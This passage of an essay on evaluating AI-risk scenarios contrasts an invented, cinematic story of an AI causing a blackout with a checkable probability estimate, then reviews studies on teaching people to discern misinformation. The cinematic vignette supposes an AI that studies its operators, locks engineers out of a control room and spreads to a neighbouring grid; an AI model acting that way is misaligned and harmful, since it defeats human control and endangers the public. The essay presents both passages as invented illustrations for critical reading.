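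Karvetski and colleagues also compared training with the rule of judging people on the marks of good reasoning, across the whole data set. After allowing for length, both raised the score for comparison classes by the same amount, but the rule improved accuracy by less than half as much as training did (0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.09).

A feature becomes less informative when writers copy it into baseless scenarios. Suppose half of all scenarios are well grounded, and that base rates appear in 60% of those and in 20% of the baseless ones. A scenario with a base rate then has a 75% chance of being well grounded. If writers start including base rates in half of the baseless scenarios, that chance drops to about 55%, only slightly above the 50% chance for any scenario.

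Features that are hard to fake remain better evidence that a scenario is well grounded. Anyone can write "we consulted many experts", but publishing a model's code lets critics find mistakes, as happened to the AI 2027 team. A prediction that could embarrass the author within a year is also risky to make without good reason to believe it.

### Two accounts of the same accident

Here are two invented passages about an AI system that causes a blackout at a power company. The first is cinematic:

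> The coldest night of January 2028. In the control room, Mara Voss watched the city vanish from her screen, one district at a time. The AI had studied its operators for 11.4 months. It knew when they slept, what they feared and which of them would hesitate. Now it locked the doors. Across the river, surgeons worked by torchlight while Mara hammered at a dead keyboard. She had warned them. By dawn, 60,000 homes were dark, and the system had already begun to whisper to the grid next door.

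The second is checkable:

> We give a 6% chance that switching planned by the company's AI tool will cut off at least 50,000 homes in 2028. Switching planned by staff has caused two blackouts of that size in 20 years, or about 10% a year. The tool will plan half of all switching, so if it is as reliable as the staff, the chance that it causes such a blackout is 5%. We add 1% because its map of the network may be out of date. The most likely way this would happen is that a contractor moves a cable, nobody updates the map, and the tool proposes switching off a line that other lines depend on. An engineer must approve each proposal. In a trial, engineers caught seven of ten planted mistakes. If they catch nine of ten in the next trial, in June 2027, we will lower our estimate to 2%. In our first draft, we estimated 9% because we had wrongly counted a blackout caused by a storm as a switching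 mistake. We have not estimated the risk of sabotage.

| Feature | Cinematic passage | Checkable passage |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the steps | None; nobody learns how the AI gained control of the doors or the network | A mechanism, with trial results for one step |
| Base rate | None | Two blackouts in 20 years, adjusted for the tool's share of the work |
| Claim that could fail | A blackout in January 2028, with no stated chance | A blackout of a defined size in 2028, and an earlier trial that could change the estimate |
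| Probability | None | 6%, with the calculation |
| Opposing actors | Mara, who can do nothing | Engineers who catch most mistakes |
| Other routes | None | Sabotage, named but not estimated |
| Depth | Most detail on the scene, least on the cause | Most detail on the cause, least on the consequences |
| Precise numbers | 11.4 months, which changes nothing | Most of them affect the estimate |
| Revision | None | 9% to 6%, with the reason |
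| Emotion | Darkness, surgeons and an ignored warning | Almost none |

A reader can check the arithmetic in the second passage. If engineers miss one mistake in ten instead of three in ten, the risk should fall to about a third, and a third of 6% is 2%. The first draft's figure also makes sense. Three blackouts in 20 years would be 15% a year, the tool's half would be 7.5%, and the same proportional increase for the outdated map gives 9%.

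The second passage also lets a critic raise specific objections that can improve the estimate, whereas a critic of the first can say only that it seems far-fetched. The extra 1% for the map looks like a guess. With only ten planted mistakes in each trial, a change from seven to nine could easily be luck, so cutting the estimate to 2% would be hasty. The staff's record may also come from years when the network was simpler.

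But both passages are invented. The company, the trial and the two blackouts do not exist, so the second passage only imitates rigour. It would be well grounded only if readers could find the company's blackout records and the trial report, and these supported the numbers. Readers can use the features in the table to see where to check, but anyone who accepts the passage because it has them has been fooled by its style.

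The first passage could also describe a real danger. An AI system might someday lock engineers out of a control room, and the passage gives no evidence against this. Its author could keep the scene with Mara and add the missing explanation in an appendix. Readers would then judge the appendix and treat the scene as an illustration.

### Can readers learn to do this?

In *Plausibility reappraisals and shifts in middle school students' climate change conceptions* (2013), the education researchers Doug Lombardi, Gale Sinatra and Michael Nussbaum had pupils compare human activity and increasing energy from the sun as explanations of current climate change. The pupils drew arrows from pieces of evidence to each explanation to show whether the evidence supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Afterwards they found the human explanation more plausible than before, and they still knew more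 about the subject six months later. A comparison group, which studied climate change without weighing the two explanations, showed no significant change.

The exercise resembles analysis of competing hypotheses, and the pupils did the kind of work a scenario's reader should do. But the teachers knew which explanation was right and supplied the evidence, so the result doesn't show that the pupils could now judge a new topic, or that they would have resisted a false explanation supported by well-chosen evidence.

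Games designed to counter misinformation are a less encouraging comparison. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, the player acts as a creator of fake news and learns six techniques, such as impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a shorter game about COVID-19. Earlier studies found that players trusted fake news less after playing, and concluded that the games worked.

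Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these studies. They separated players' ability to tell true from fake items from their general readiness to call items fake. Their measure of ability is the chance that someone rates a random true item as more reliable than a random fake one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Their measure of wariness runs from −1 to 1. These are the results from two experiments that included a control group:

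| Group | Ability before | Ability after | Wariness before | Wariness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News* players | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Their control group | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| *Go Viral!* players | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Their control group | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

In both experiments, players became much warier, so their acceptance threshold rose, but their discrimination improved by only 0.01 more than the control group's. The largest study, with 13,564 players, found a small rise in discrimination, from 0.88 to 0.91. However, it had no control group and used only two true items.

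Supporters of the games have since published a larger analysis with the opposite result. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) combined 33 experiments involving 37,025 people. They found that games and videos of this kind improved discrimination without making people more sceptical in general.

Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this analysis impressive but notes that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If the group's fake items have unrealistically obvious signs of falsehood, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news, and more experiments of the same kind would not reveal the problem. He also cites an independent study in which training made people more sceptical but no better at telling true news from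 false. The dispute remains open, and given the larger analysis, it is too early to conclude that such training only makes people more distrustful.

Leder, Schellinger and colleagues report in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that players of games about misinformation became better at recognising it when the games included exercises with feedback. This makes sense because someone who learns only the tricks of fake news doesn't find out how often true news also uses emotional language.

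Both the climate lessons and the games are evidence by analogy, because neither involved scenarios about the future. A course on scenarios would run into the problem of imitation sooner, because authors could use its list of good signs to decide what to add. Feedback would also be harder to give, because nobody yet knows which scenarios are right. A teacher could instead grade students on whether they find the unsupported step or notice that a source does not support the claim it is cited for. Some of the exercises would need to contain no such fault, so that students don't learn only to be suspicious.
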